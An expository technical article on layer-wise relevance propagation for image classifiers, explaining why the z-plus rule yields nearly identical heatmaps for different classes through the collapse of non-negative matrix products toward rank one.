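# Class insensitivity and rank collapse in positive relevance propagation

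## How relevance propagation turns a class score into a heatmap

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining what a neural network did with a particular input. For an image, LRP takes the network's score for one class and passes it backward layer by layer until every pixel has a number. These numbers are then shown as colours to form a heatmap. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers, and researchers have since extended it to transformers and other architectures. Each method has its own rule for how a neuron divides its score among the neurons that feed it, and the rules differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions.

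### The classifier and the question

The classifiers are stacks of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs (activations) of neurons in the layer below by learned weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. In the hidden layers, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so hidden activations are never negative. The top layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU. Its outputs are the raw class scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. LRP normally explains one of these logits.

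A relevance map scores how much each pixel contributed to that logit on that image. Bach and colleagues wanted the pixel scores to add up to the network's output, with positive scores marking evidence for the class and negative scores evidence against it. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the task as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the input features. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, explicitly point out that this differs from asking what would happen if the image changed. Blanking out a pixel with a score of 0.3 won't necessarily lower the logit by 0.3.

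Requiring the pixel relevances to sum to the logit is only a weak constraint. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that spreading the logit evenly over all the pixels would satisfy it, as would assigning all of it to the first pixel. Everything informative in the map therefore has to come from the propagation rule.

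### Four rules for sharing relevance

A neuron j receives input from neurons i in the layer below. The activation of neuron i is a_i, the weight from i to j is w_ij, and the contribution of i to j is z_ij = a_i w_ij. We define z⁺_ij as z_ij if the contribution is positive and zero otherwise, and z⁻_ij as z_ij if the contribution is negative and zero otherwise. Each rule determines what share of the relevance already assigned to neuron j goes to neuron i.

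The z-rule, or LRP-0, shares in proportion to the signed contributions:

z_ij / Σ_k z_kj

The z-plus rule ignores the negative ones:

z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj

The alpha-beta rule normalizes the two signs separately and then weights them, with β ≥ 0 and α − β = 1:

α z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj − β z⁻_ij / Σ_k z⁻_kj

The gamma rule, which *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) credits to Montavon and co-workers, keeps the signed contributions but gives the positive ones extra weight, with γ ≥ 0:

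(z_ij + γ z⁺_ij) / Σ_k (z_kj + γ z⁺_kj)

Suppose that neuron j has three inputs with activations 1, 2 and 1 and weights 3, 1 and −1, and no bias. The contributions are 3, 2 and −1, and they sum to 4. The first three rules then give these shares:

| Rule | Input 1 (contribution 3) | Input 2 (contribution 2) | Input 3 (contribution −1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1 |
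| z-plus | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |

If neuron j holds a relevance of 10, the third input receives −2.5 under the z-rule, nothing under z-plus and −10 under alpha-beta. The last figure is disproportionate because the alpha-beta rule normalizes the negative contributions among themselves. A lone negative input therefore always receives −β times the neuron's relevance, even if its contribution is only −0.001.

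The z-plus rule is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) note in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that the gamma rule approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows without limit. At γ = 0, the gamma rule reduces to the z-rule. For the example neuron, γ = 10 already brings the shares to about 0.61, 0.41 and −0.02.

Papers write the alpha-beta rule in different ways. Binder and colleagues use a single parameter and write 1 + β where others write α, so their β = 0 is z-plus and their β = 1 is α = 2, β = 1. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two terms and require α + β = 1, and Gibaru and Nyiri still do so. The last row of the table then becomes α = 2, β = −1. Bach and colleagues also give α = β = 1/2 as an example. In the three-input case, this produces shares of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the largest share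 goes to the one input with a negative contribution, which cannot happen when α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0.

### The backward pass as a product of matrices

Number the layers from 1 for the pixels to n + 1 for the logits, and let r_l be the list of relevances at layer l. For each pair of neighbouring layers, collect the shares in a transition matrix Z_l, with one row for each neuron in layer l and one column for each neuron in layer l + 1. Column j holds the shares that upper neuron j hands down, such as (0.60, 0.40, 0) in the z-plus row above. A neuron in layer l receives the sum of what all the upper neurons send it, so one backward step is a matrix multiplication:

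r_l = Z_l r_{l+1}

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the rules in this form. The pass begins with a start vector q, which places relevance on the output neurons: usually the explained logit at one class and zero at all the others. Applying the steps in turn gives the relevance map:

r_1 = Z_1 Z_2 ... Z_n q

Some authors put a 1 in place of the logit. That rescales the whole map and changes nothing else, since every step is linear.

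The ordinary parts of an image network all fit this scheme. A convolution is a linear layer whose matrix is mostly zeros, because each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. A ReLU passes relevance through unchanged. A max-pooling neuron outputs its largest input and passes all its relevance back to that input, so its column has a single 1. A bias can count as one more input with a fixed activation of 1. If the example neuron also had a bias of 1, the z-rule's denominator would be 5, and the bias would absorb a fifth of the relevance.

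The entries of the transition matrices depend on the weights and on the activations that the image produced, but not on q. Explaining "dog" instead of "cat" for the same image therefore changes only the start vector, which is propagated through the same matrices.

### Conservation and probability

Bach and colleagues built LRP around a conservation law, which requires that the total relevance should be the same at every layer, so that the pixel scores sum to the logit. In matrix terms, this means that every column of every Z_l sums to one. Each column holds the shares of one upper neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. When the entries of Z_l r_{l+1} are added up, each upper neuron's relevance is therefore multiplied by its column sum. If every column sums to one, the total at layer l equals the total at layer l + 1 for any relevances. Binder and colleagues define a conserving method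 by this column condition.

All four rules normally meet this condition because they divide by the sum over k. Exceptions occur when a denominator has no terms to sum. If a neuron has only positive contributions, the β term drops out, so with α = 2 the neuron's column sums to 2 and the relevance passing through it doubles. The z-plus rule needs at least one positive contribution. An active ReLU neuron always has one if the bias counts as an input, and an inactive neuron has zero activation, so it receives no relevance to pass on.

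Conservation does little to limit the size of individual scores. In the alpha-beta row of the table, the shares sum to 1 but their absolute values sum to 3, and this excess can compound from layer to layer. Binder and colleagues prove that if the starting relevances are non-negative and sum to one, the positive scores t layers down add up to at most 2^(t−1) (1 + β)^t. For β = 1 and five layers, this bound is 512, with negative scores offsetting nearly all of it. With β = 0, every score stays between 0 and 1.

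The case β = 0, the z-plus rule, is special because its columns are non-negative as well as summing to one, which makes each column a probability distribution. Column j can therefore describe a random step from neuron j to one of its inputs, with probability equal to that input's share. From the example neuron, a walker would move to the first input with probability 0.6, to the second with probability 0.4, and never to the third. If q is 1 at "cat" and 0 elsewhere, the walker starts at the cat logit and steps downward until it reaches a pixel. Each pixel's relevance is the probability that the walker arrives there.

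*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) extends this picture to conserving rules in general. It assigns relevance to complete paths through the network, with one neuron per layer. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevances of all paths through it, just as a marginal probability is a sum of joint probabilities. Under a signed rule, the path relevances still sum to one, but some are negative and so cannot be interpreted as a random walker's probabilities.

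### Why researchers wanted positive-only rules

The first reason was numerical, since the z-rule divides by a sum that can come close to zero. If the third contribution in the example were −4.9 instead of −1, the sum would be 0.1 and the z-rule's shares would be 30, 20 and −49, while the z-plus shares would stay at 0.60, 0.40 and 0. Bach and colleagues proposed two remedies. One adds a small constant to the denominator, and the constant absorbs some of the relevance. The other treats positive and negative contributions separately, which led to the alpha-beta rule.

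In a ReLU network, the explosion is smaller than the size of the shares implies. The z-rule there equals the gradient times the input, and a neuron whose sum is 0.1 tends to hold correspondingly little relevance, so the huge shares multiply a small number. The relevance can still jump, however. When a slight change in the image switches the neuron off, the positive and negative amounts it was sending to its inputs under the z-rule disappear at once, whereas under z-plus they have already shrunk towards zero by then. Gibaru and Nyiri measured the effect on VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image classifier. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 moved the z-rule's map by 1.5%, against 0.06 to 0.11% for the other rules they compared, including z-plus. Positive-only maps also look smoother, because without negative shares, neighbouring pixels cannot end up with large scores of opposite sign.

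Montavon and colleagues also had a second, conceptual motive: they wanted heatmaps whose scores sum to the output and are never negative. Together these conditions force the map to be blank when the network's score is zero, whereas a signed rule could show strong positive and negative regions that cancel. They acknowledged that this assumes the model has found no evidence against the class. Bach and colleagues had earlier considered a rule that gives every input the same sign as the output, but judged the resulting interpretation unrealistic for many classification problems.

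Montavon and colleagues derived the z-plus rule by a method they call deep Taylor decomposition, which applies a Taylor expansion to each neuron separately. A Taylor expansion approximates a function around a reference point using its slope there. Here the reference point is a set of inputs at which the neuron's output just reaches zero, and each input gets credit for its part in the rise from there to the actual output. Many reference points meet this condition. Since ReLU activations cannot be negative, they choose one that keeps the inputs nonnegative. To reach it, they reduce all the inputs with positive weights by the same fraction and leave the inputs with negative weights unchanged.

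In the example, the positive contributions total 5 and the negative one is −1, so the neuron reaches zero once the positive inputs have lost 80% of their value. By then the first contribution has dropped by 2.4 and the second by 1.6, which gives them shares of 0.6 and 0.4 of the total drop, as in the table. The third input gets no relevance because its value is the same at the reference point. Opposing evidence therefore gets no relevance because of the choice of reference point, and a different choice would have given a different rule. The derivation is exact for a network with one hidden layer and no positive biases. For deeper networks it relies on an approximation, in which a neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor set mainly by the layers above. Pixels can take negative values, so the bottom layer has a separate rule, also designed to keep the scores non-negative.

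Montavon and colleagues tested the approach on a network with 400 hidden neurons that detected a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Most of the relevance was assigned to the target digit. The pixel scores summed almost exactly to the network's output, whereas those from a Taylor expansion of the whole network were off by 24.5 on average, on a scale where a detected digit scores 100.

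Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, reached the same rule from a model of human visual attention. The neurons of a layer compete, and the probability that an input "wins", given that upper neuron j has won, is proportional to its activation times its weight if the weight is positive, and zero otherwise. When activations are non-negative, this probability is the z-plus share, as *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) also notes. Unlike Montavon, Zhang and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that a neuron's activation reflects its confidence that it has detected a visual feature, so a strongly active input with a positive weight is the most likely cause of the activity above.

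The rule has been used well beyond computer vision research. In 2019, Böhle and colleagues, whom Sixt and colleagues cite, applied it to brain scans to locate evidence for Alzheimer's disease. *Excitation Backprop* also allows the start vector q to be any probability distribution over the outputs, not just a single class. Since the map is a linear function of q, a start vector that is half "cat" and half "dog" gives exactly the average of the cat and dog maps.

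## Heatmaps that do not change with the class explained

When applied to a deep image classifier, the z-plus rule usually produces almost the same heatmap for the class "cat" as for the class "dog". This is called class insensitivity. Several research groups noticed it from 2016 onward, and most proposed a fix before anyone had a good explanation.

### What class insensitivity means

For a given image and trained network, let h_c be the map a propagation rule produces from a start vector with a 1 at class c and zeros elsewhere. The rule is class-insensitive on this image if h_c and h_d are nearly equal for different classes c and d.

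If the pass starts from the logit instead of from 1, the maps need normalizing before they are compared. For example, if the cat logit is 12 and the dog logit is 3, a three-pixel image might get the scores (6, 3, 3) for "cat" and (1.5, 0.75, 0.75) for "dog". The first map is four times as strong only because the cat logit is four times as large. Dividing each map by its total gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for both. A negative logit can also flip the sign of every score in the map, as Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues point out for the alpha-beta rule in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019). Dividing by the total removes this flip too.

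Under z-plus, the normalized maps are probability distributions over the pixels. The absolute differences between two maps sum to between 0 (identical maps) and 2 (no pixel has relevance in both), and half that sum is the share of relevance that would have to move to turn one map into the other. For signed rules, the total relevance can be close to zero, so dividing by it works poorly, and researchers rescale the maps in other ways or use measures such as rank correlation. No measure has an agreed cutoff for "nearly equal". In practice, researchers compare the change with how much other methods' maps change on the same images.

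A class-insensitive map still depends on the image. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, call LRP's maps "instance-specific, but not class-discriminative". The transition matrices contain the activations, so a new photograph gives a new map, which usually traces the objects in the picture. The fault is easy to miss because the "dog" map of a dog photograph shows the dog, which gives the viewer no reason to check the "teapot" map and find that it shows the dog too.

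Two maps can also agree because the network uses the same pixels for both classes. In a photograph of a single cat, the logits for "Persian cat" and "Siamese cat" should both depend on the fur and the ears, so near-identical maps for that pair are weak evidence of class insensitivity. The same doubt applies to a comparison in *CASE* (2025), which measured how much the most salient 5% of pixels overlap between a network's top two classes. Grad-CAM and AblationCAM, which build their maps from the activations of a late convolutional layer, often failed to give significantly different maps for the two classes, especially on ResNet and VGG networks. On DenseNet, nearly every method gave significantly different maps. A network's top two classes tend to be similar, so some of the overlap may be correct.

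A better test uses classes that should depend on different pixels, such as two objects side by side. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked that networks do treat such objects separately. They replaced either the object or the rest of the picture with the average colour, and the logit for the object's class fell more when they hid the object. One of their two datasets was PASCAL VOC, where photographs often contain several kinds of object, so the rest of the picture could include other objects. On average, then, the logits for two objects in one picture depend mainly on different regions, so shared evidence is a poor explanation for identical maps.

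### From pictures to measurements

Zhang and colleagues published an early example in 2016. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. They dealt with this by subtracting a second map. Sixt and colleagues later listed six papers that had already noted the problem, including one by Montavon and co-workers, so it was known among the people who developed these rules.

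Gu and colleagues tested whether heatmaps change with the class explained. They used AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied z-plus in every layer except the first, where they used a special rule for pixel values, and made four maps per image. Three maps explained the network's three highest-scoring classes. The fourth explained ten classes together, drawn at random from the top hundred so that the starting scores would be positive. All four maps were almost identical.

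The fourth map is the most informative, because ten random classes are less likely than the top three to share their evidence. But it isn't a perfect control. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so the top hundred classes for a photograph of a dog may be mostly other dogs. Gu and colleagues also judged the similarity by eye. Gu's later thesis, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2022), repeats the finding and the standard behind it, that the objects visible in a map should match the class it explains.

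Kohlbrenner and colleagues explained VGG-16's logits for a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog that appear in the same photograph. With z-plus in every layer, the two maps highlighted the same areas. So did the maps from guided backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, and from PatternAttribution, which adjusts the weights using signal directions estimated from data. They also described the z-rule's maps as hardly discriminative, though these were so noisy that they were difficult to read. When they used different rules in different layers, the maps distinguished the cat from the dog. VGG-16 had evidently learned to tell the two animals apart within one picture, even though it was trained with only one label per image, and using z-plus in every layer lost that information during the backward pass.

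Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by using z-plus to explain VGG-16's output for one picture twice, once for the class "Persian cat" and once for "King Charles spaniel". They rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1 and found that the L1 norm of the difference was 0.000371. If that figure is an average over pixels, a typical pixel changed by less than 0.04% of the scale, and if it is a sum, by far less. Either change is too small to see in a heatmap.

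They then ran a larger test on 200 images from ImageNet's validation set. For each image they made one map for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen logit, and compared the two using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The affected methods, including z-plus, scored very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. A random class out of 1,000 will seldom resemble the correct one, so evidence shared by the two classes can't explain scores near 1. The scores of the unaffected methods show that even maps that respond to the class have much in common, because both maps come from the activations of the same image.

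*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) provides an independent check of class sensitivity, and its results show that an average distance can mislead. It compares maps for two fixed classes on 1,000 ImageNet images with VGG-19, using the average L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). The distance was large for plain gradients and a close variant of the z-rule, and small for guided backprop. Deep Taylor decomposition, which uses z-plus in the hidden layers, came out in between, but this average did not reflect moderate sensitivity to the class. For some images the two maps were almost the same, with a distance of zero. For the rest, one class had a negative logit and its map was blank, which made the distance large. The maps did not show where the evidence for the two classes differed in either case.

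More recently, Gibaru and Nyiri compared the pixel rankings in the maps for the top two classes and found a correlation of 1.00 for z-plus and 0.76 for the z-rule.

### The masks-and-switches explanation

Gu and colleagues also looked for the cause of their findings, and ruled out approximation error in the Taylor expansion behind z-plus, which keeps only the first-order terms. They proved that, under the same assumptions, including all the higher-order terms gives the same rules. But they objected to one of those assumptions, that each neuron's relevance equals its activation, which they said holds only at the last layer.

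Their own explanation rests on two things that the forward pass leaves behind. The ReLU masks record which neurons are active, and the pooling switches record which input won in each max-pooling window. Both depend on the image and neither depends on the class. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In the backward pass, relevance reaches only active neurons, and at a max-pooling layer only the winning inputs.
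2. The same neurons in each layer therefore receive non-zero relevance, whichever class the pass starts from.
3. The same pixels receive non-zero relevance at the end, and this pattern is what a viewer sees in the map.

They concede that the amounts "may be slightly different" from class to class, but treat the pattern as decisive, citing earlier findings that almost all the information about an image lies in which neurons are active rather than in their exact values. The idea had a precedent in research on older visualization methods. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi had compared several ways of running a network in reverse. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* cites them among those who saw that guided backprop and its predecessor, the deconvnet, give nearly the same map for different classes.

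The last step is weak because two maps can be non-zero at the same pixels and still look very different. For example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same pattern of non-zero values but opposite emphasis. The masks and switches don't determine how much relevance each pixel receives, so they can't explain why the amounts agree. The second step isn't quite right for z-plus either. In the layer just below the logits, a neuron receives relevance from the cat logit only if its weight to that logit is positive. The cat and dog passes therefore start from partly different sets of neurons, and whatever makes the maps alike must happen in lower layers.

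The explanation also applies to methods whose maps do change with the class. The z-rule sends relevance through the same active neurons and the same inputs selected by pooling as z-plus, so by this reasoning its maps should be just as insensitive. Gu and colleagues accept something close to this, since they also apply the argument to the plain gradient. But on VGG-19, the maps from plain gradients and the close variant of the z-rule both changed clearly with the class, and the random-logit test also separated gradient-based methods from the affected ones.

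Sixt and colleagues reject the explanation in one sentence, saying that "missing" masks and switches do not cause the insensitivity. That wording doesn't quite match the claim by Gu and colleagues, who attribute the insensitivity to the presence of masks and switches. The rejection still holds, because the comparison between the two rules keeps the masks and switches fixed and changes only how each neuron distributes its relevance. Sixt and colleagues instead attribute the insensitivity to the repeated multiplication of non-negative matrices.

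*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* provides evidence on pooling from a small handwritten-digit network with two convolutional layers and only one max-pooling layer. Deep Taylor decomposition was still class-insensitive on this network, with the same mixture of identical and blank maps. The deconvnet, which uses the switches but ignores the ReLU masks, was insensitive on VGG-19 but sensitive here, and the paper suggests that having fewer pooling layers may be the reason. So the switches may well matter for the deconvnet, but removing most of them did not make z-plus class-sensitive.

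Masks and switches probably explain part of the resemblance between maps, because under every rule a pixel that no active path reaches gets no relevance for any class. This would help explain why the z-rule's maps for two classes have a rank correlation as high as 0.76, and perhaps why Kohlbrenner and colleagues could hardly tell them apart by eye. The near-perfect agreement under z-plus must have an additional cause.

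### Why single-object datasets hid the problem

MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the usual test sets for image classifiers, label each picture with one class, and most of the pictures show one main object. Sixt and colleagues give this as a main reason so few people noticed the insensitivity. If the only object in the picture is a dog, a map that marks every object marks the dog, so it passes both a visual check and a comparison with a box drawn around the dog.

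Kohlbrenner and colleagues' localization scores fit this account. They measured the share of a map's positive relevance that falls inside the object's bounding box, for about 15,000 image-class pairs from PASCAL VOC and for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In the table, small objects are those whose boxes cover at most a quarter of the image, and the uniform map spreads relevance evenly over all pixels.

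| Rule | PASCAL VOC, all objects | PASCAL VOC, small objects | ImageNet, all objects | ImageNet, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| z-plus | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
| Uniform map | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

Z-plus beats the z-rule on ImageNet but loses to it on PASCAL VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the extra objects in PASCAL VOC, which also attract relevance under the alpha-beta rule. But they used a different network for each dataset, and they think the z-rule did worse on ImageNet because VGG-16 is deeper and its gradients are noisier. The table therefore can't separate the images' effect on the reversal from the networks' effect.

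*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* reports the fraction of the highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the object's bounding box, on more than 5,000 ImageNet images with fairly small objects. Deep Taylor decomposition scored 0.427 on VGG-19 and 0.441 on ResNet-50, while the close variant of the z-rule scored 0.307 and 0.292. Anyone choosing between the two methods by this localization score would therefore have preferred deep Taylor decomposition, even though it is insensitive to the class.

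Montavon and colleagues included a second object, the distractor, in their early digit test. But they explained only one detection score, so there was no heatmap for a second class to compare with the first. Their network was also far smaller than VGG-16.

Sixt and colleagues offer two more reasons for the delay. First, nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real network, so readers can easily blame the network when a map looks unreasonable. If the "dog" map highlights a cat, a reader can suppose that the network uses cats as context for dogs, and networks do learn such associations. Second, the insensitivity may do little harm in some applications. Their example is the work on Alzheimer's disease, where small local features are enough to predict the diagnosis and the disease affects the whole brain, so a scan contains no competing object. Even there, if the maps for "patient" and "healthy"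 coincide, a doctor can't use them to tell which regions raised the score for the disease and which lowered it.

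## Why a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one

The backward pass multiplies the start vector by Z_1 Z_2 ... Z_n. If the start vector has a 1 at one class and zeros elsewhere, the result is that class's column of the product. The columns of the product are therefore the relevance maps of the individual classes, and a rule is class-insensitive on an image when these columns are nearly the same.

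If every column is a multiple of a single column u, the product has rank one and can be written as u γᵀ, where the entry γ_j is the multiple for column j. Multiplying this matrix by any start vector q gives u (γᵀq). The result is always a multiple of u, and q affects only its size and sign. If every column also sums to one, all the columns are identical and every class gets the same map.

A rank-one product also makes the map independent of the upper layers. If the lower matrices, Z_1 to Z_k, multiply to something close to u γᵀ, the map will look like u whatever relevance the layers above k pass to layer k + 1. Explaining another class or replacing the upper layers' weights changes that relevance but not the lower matrices, so the map is insensitive to both for the same reason.

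### The shrinking cone

Sixt and colleagues explain the collapse with a theorem about an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on, with sizes that allow multiplication. The theorem has these conditions:

- The number of rows and columns stays below some fixed bound.
- No matrix has a column of zeros.
- The sequence has a limit. If matrices of several sizes occur, the entries settle down separately for each size.
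- The limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns.

The theorem then states that the product A_1 A_2 A_3 ... converges to a rank-one matrix. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal if no row has a positive entry in both. In a network, two upper neurons have orthogonal columns if no lower neuron receives relevance from both.

With 2×2 matrices, the two columns of A_1 can be drawn as arrows in the positive quadrant, and their non-negative combinations fill the cone between them. Each column of A_1 A_2 is such a combination, with weights taken from A_2, so it lies inside this cone. The columns of A_1 A_2 A_3 lie inside the new, narrower cone, and so on. For example, if every factor is the matrix with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), the angle between the columns is 33 degrees for one factor, 10 degrees for the product of two, and 3 degrees for the product of three.

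The proof tracks the widest angle in the cone:

1. Let s_n be the cosine of the largest angle between two columns of the product of the first n matrices. A cosine of 1 means that all columns point the same way.
2. The new columns are non-negative combinations of the old ones, so the largest angle cannot grow. The sequence s_n never falls and cannot exceed 1, so it converges.
3. Suppose it converges to something below 1. Then either some pair of columns stays closer together than the widest pair, by a fixed factor, or the angles between all pairs approach the same non-zero value.
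4. In both cases, another multiplication raises s_n by a factor greater than 1, unless certain products of entries in the new matrix are zero. If those products don't vanish in the limit, infinitely many such factors would push the cosine above 1, which is impossible.
5. The products can vanish only if the limit matrix has a zero column, has orthogonal columns or already has rank one. The theorem excludes the first two possibilities, and the third gives the desired result anyway.

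Excluding orthogonal columns is necessary. The identity matrix is non-negative and its columns sum to one, but multiplying it by itself leaves it unchanged. *On the convergence of doubly stochastic Markov chains* (Bouthat, Doyon and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example. Four states form two pairs, and each step moves from one pair to a random member of the other. Two walkers who start in different pairs therefore never meet, and the powers of the matrix alternate between two forms. The paper points out that two earlier papers stated convergence results that overlook exceptions of this kind.

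Sixt and colleagues credit Hajnal (1976) and Friedland (2006) with similar theorems for square matrices, which predate relevance propagation. They also show how to derive their theorem from Friedland's. Because the matrix sizes are bounded, consecutive matrices can be grouped into blocks whose products are square.

However, the conditions listed above are slightly too weak for matrices in general. Suppose every matrix in the product has the columns (1, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). No column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The n-th power has the columns (1, 0, 0), (2ⁿ − 1, 2ⁿ, 0) and (2ⁿ − 1, 0, 2ⁿ). The angle between the last two starts at 78 degrees and approaches 60, so the cone does not shrink to a single ray. The n-th power divided by 2ⁿ approaches a matrix of rank two.

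The gap in the proof is a step that treats all columns of the running product as having length 1, on the grounds that angles don't depend on length. But the next columns are sums of the current ones, so the angles between them depend on the current columns' lengths. In the example, the other two columns have the column (1, 0, 0) in common, but its length stays at 1 while theirs roughly double each time, so it soon contributes almost nothing to them.

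Stronger conditions rule the example out. *Contractive inhomogeneous products of non-negative matrices* (1979), which builds on Hajnal's work, requires every product of some fixed number of the matrices to have only positive entries. The example fails this requirement because its powers always contain zeros. Without such a requirement, there can be several limiting directions. *Projective convergence of columns for inhomogeneous products of matrices with nonnegative entries* (2009) uses a different condition and proves only that products of d × d matrices have between 1 and d limiting directions.

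The gap does not affect the z-plus rule, where every column of each matrix sums to one. The columns of the product also sum to one, so their lengths remain comparable. Dividing each column in the example by its sum gives (1, 0, 0), (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/3, 0, 2/3). The powers of this matrix collapse to rank one, as all three columns approach (1, 0, 0).

### Two walkers that meet

When the columns sum to one, a shorter argument also gives a rate of convergence. Under z-plus, a class's map gives the probability that a random walker starting at that class's logit ends at each pixel. Suppose one walker starts at "cat" and another at "dog". If they reach the same neuron, their next steps have the same probabilities, so they can continue together to the same pixel. The two maps therefore differ by at most the probability that the walkers never meet.

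Suppose the walkers stand on upper neurons j and k. Column j gives the step probabilities for one and column k those for the other. The walkers' steps can be coordinated, as long as each still follows its own column, and the best coordination brings them to the same input i with probability min(Z_ij, Z_ik). Adding this up over all the inputs gives the overlap of the two columns. The contraction coefficient of the layer is 1 minus the smallest overlap between any two columns:

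τ(Z) = 1 − min over j, k of Σ_i min(Z_ij, Z_ik)

It also equals half the largest distance between two columns:

τ(Z) = ½ max over j, k of Σ_i |Z_ij − Z_ik|

Whichever neurons the walkers stand on, they fail to meet in this layer with probability at most τ(Z). Over n layers, they fail to meet with probability at most

τ(Z_1) τ(Z_2) ... τ(Z_n)

This product bounds the share of relevance that would have to move to turn the cat map into the dog map. If the start vectors already overlap, as when one is half "cat" and half "dog" and the other is pure "dog", the bound shrinks in proportion to their initial difference.

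The coefficient has several names. *Consensus over Random Graph Processes* (2011) calls the version with overlaps Dobrushin's ergodicity coefficient, while *Gossip over Holonomic Graphs* (2021) uses the version with distances. Both are about groups of agents who repeatedly average their values until they agree, mathematically the same problem with rows and columns exchanged. *RESIST* (2025), on machine learning distributed over many computers, credits the product bound to Hajnal and Bartlett (1958). It also gives a simple bound on the coefficient. In the terms used here, τ is at most 1 − g if a single lower neuron receives a share of at least g from every upper neuron.

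Neumann and Schneider (1997), in *Partial norms and the convergence of general products of matrices*, show that the influence of the starting point vanishes if the sum of 1 − τ over all the layers is infinite. This holds for any order of multiplication, and it doesn't require the matrices to approach a limit, which would be an awkward assumption for a network whose layers all differ. The sum is finite if τ approaches 1 quickly enough. For instance, if two-neuron layers have coefficients 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, half of the original difference can remain no matter how many layers there are.

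The order does affect the common map. *On Backward Product of Stochastic Matrices* (2011) traces to Hajnal the distinction between weak ergodicity, where the starting point loses its influence, and strong ergodicity, where the distribution also converges, and notes that products extended on the left can behave differently from products extended on the right. Adding a layer at the top of a network extends Z_1 ... Z_n on the right. The new columns are weighted averages of the old ones, so once the old columns agree, the map no longer changes. Adding a layer at the bottom extends the product on the left. The maps for different classes still move closer together, but each new layer can change the map they share.

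Gibaru and Nyiri prove that starting the z-plus walk at any hidden neuron gives a probability distribution over the inputs. The class map is the average of these distributions over a layer's neurons, weighted by the relevance each neuron received. The class determines only the weights, so it makes little difference to the map if the layer's neurons all have similar distributions.

Biases complicate this slightly, because a walker can end at a bias instead of a pixel. Gibaru and Nyiri found that under z-plus, biases absorbed an average of 16% of the logit on VGG-16. Different classes may lose different amounts to biases, so their pixel scores can have different totals. The 1979 result on non-negative products still applies if its positivity condition holds, because it concerns directions and does not require columns to sum to one.

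### Positive and signed shares compared

In this example, every layer of the network has two neurons and uses the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The columns overlap by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the contraction coefficient is 0.3. For comparison, a second matrix has columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which also sum to one, so it also conserves relevance. The table shows the first neuron's relevance after each layer. The second neuron's relevance is 1 minus that amount.

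| Layers passed | Non-negative: "cat" | Non-negative: "dog" | Difference | Signed: "cat" | Signed: "dog" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 5 | −4 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.027 | 14 | −13 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.5749 | 0.5668 | 0.0081 | 41 | −40 | 81 |
| 5 | 0.57247 | 0.57004 | 0.00243 | 122 | −121 | 243 |

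With non-negative shares, the difference between the classes shrinks to 0.3 of its size in every layer and is about 0.0024 after five layers, whereas with signed shares it triples. Conservation therefore can't explain why the maps agree. It fixes the total relevance, but two maps with the same total can differ by any amount. Their difference always sums to zero, and conservation doesn't limit how much a layer stretches or shrinks such a vector.

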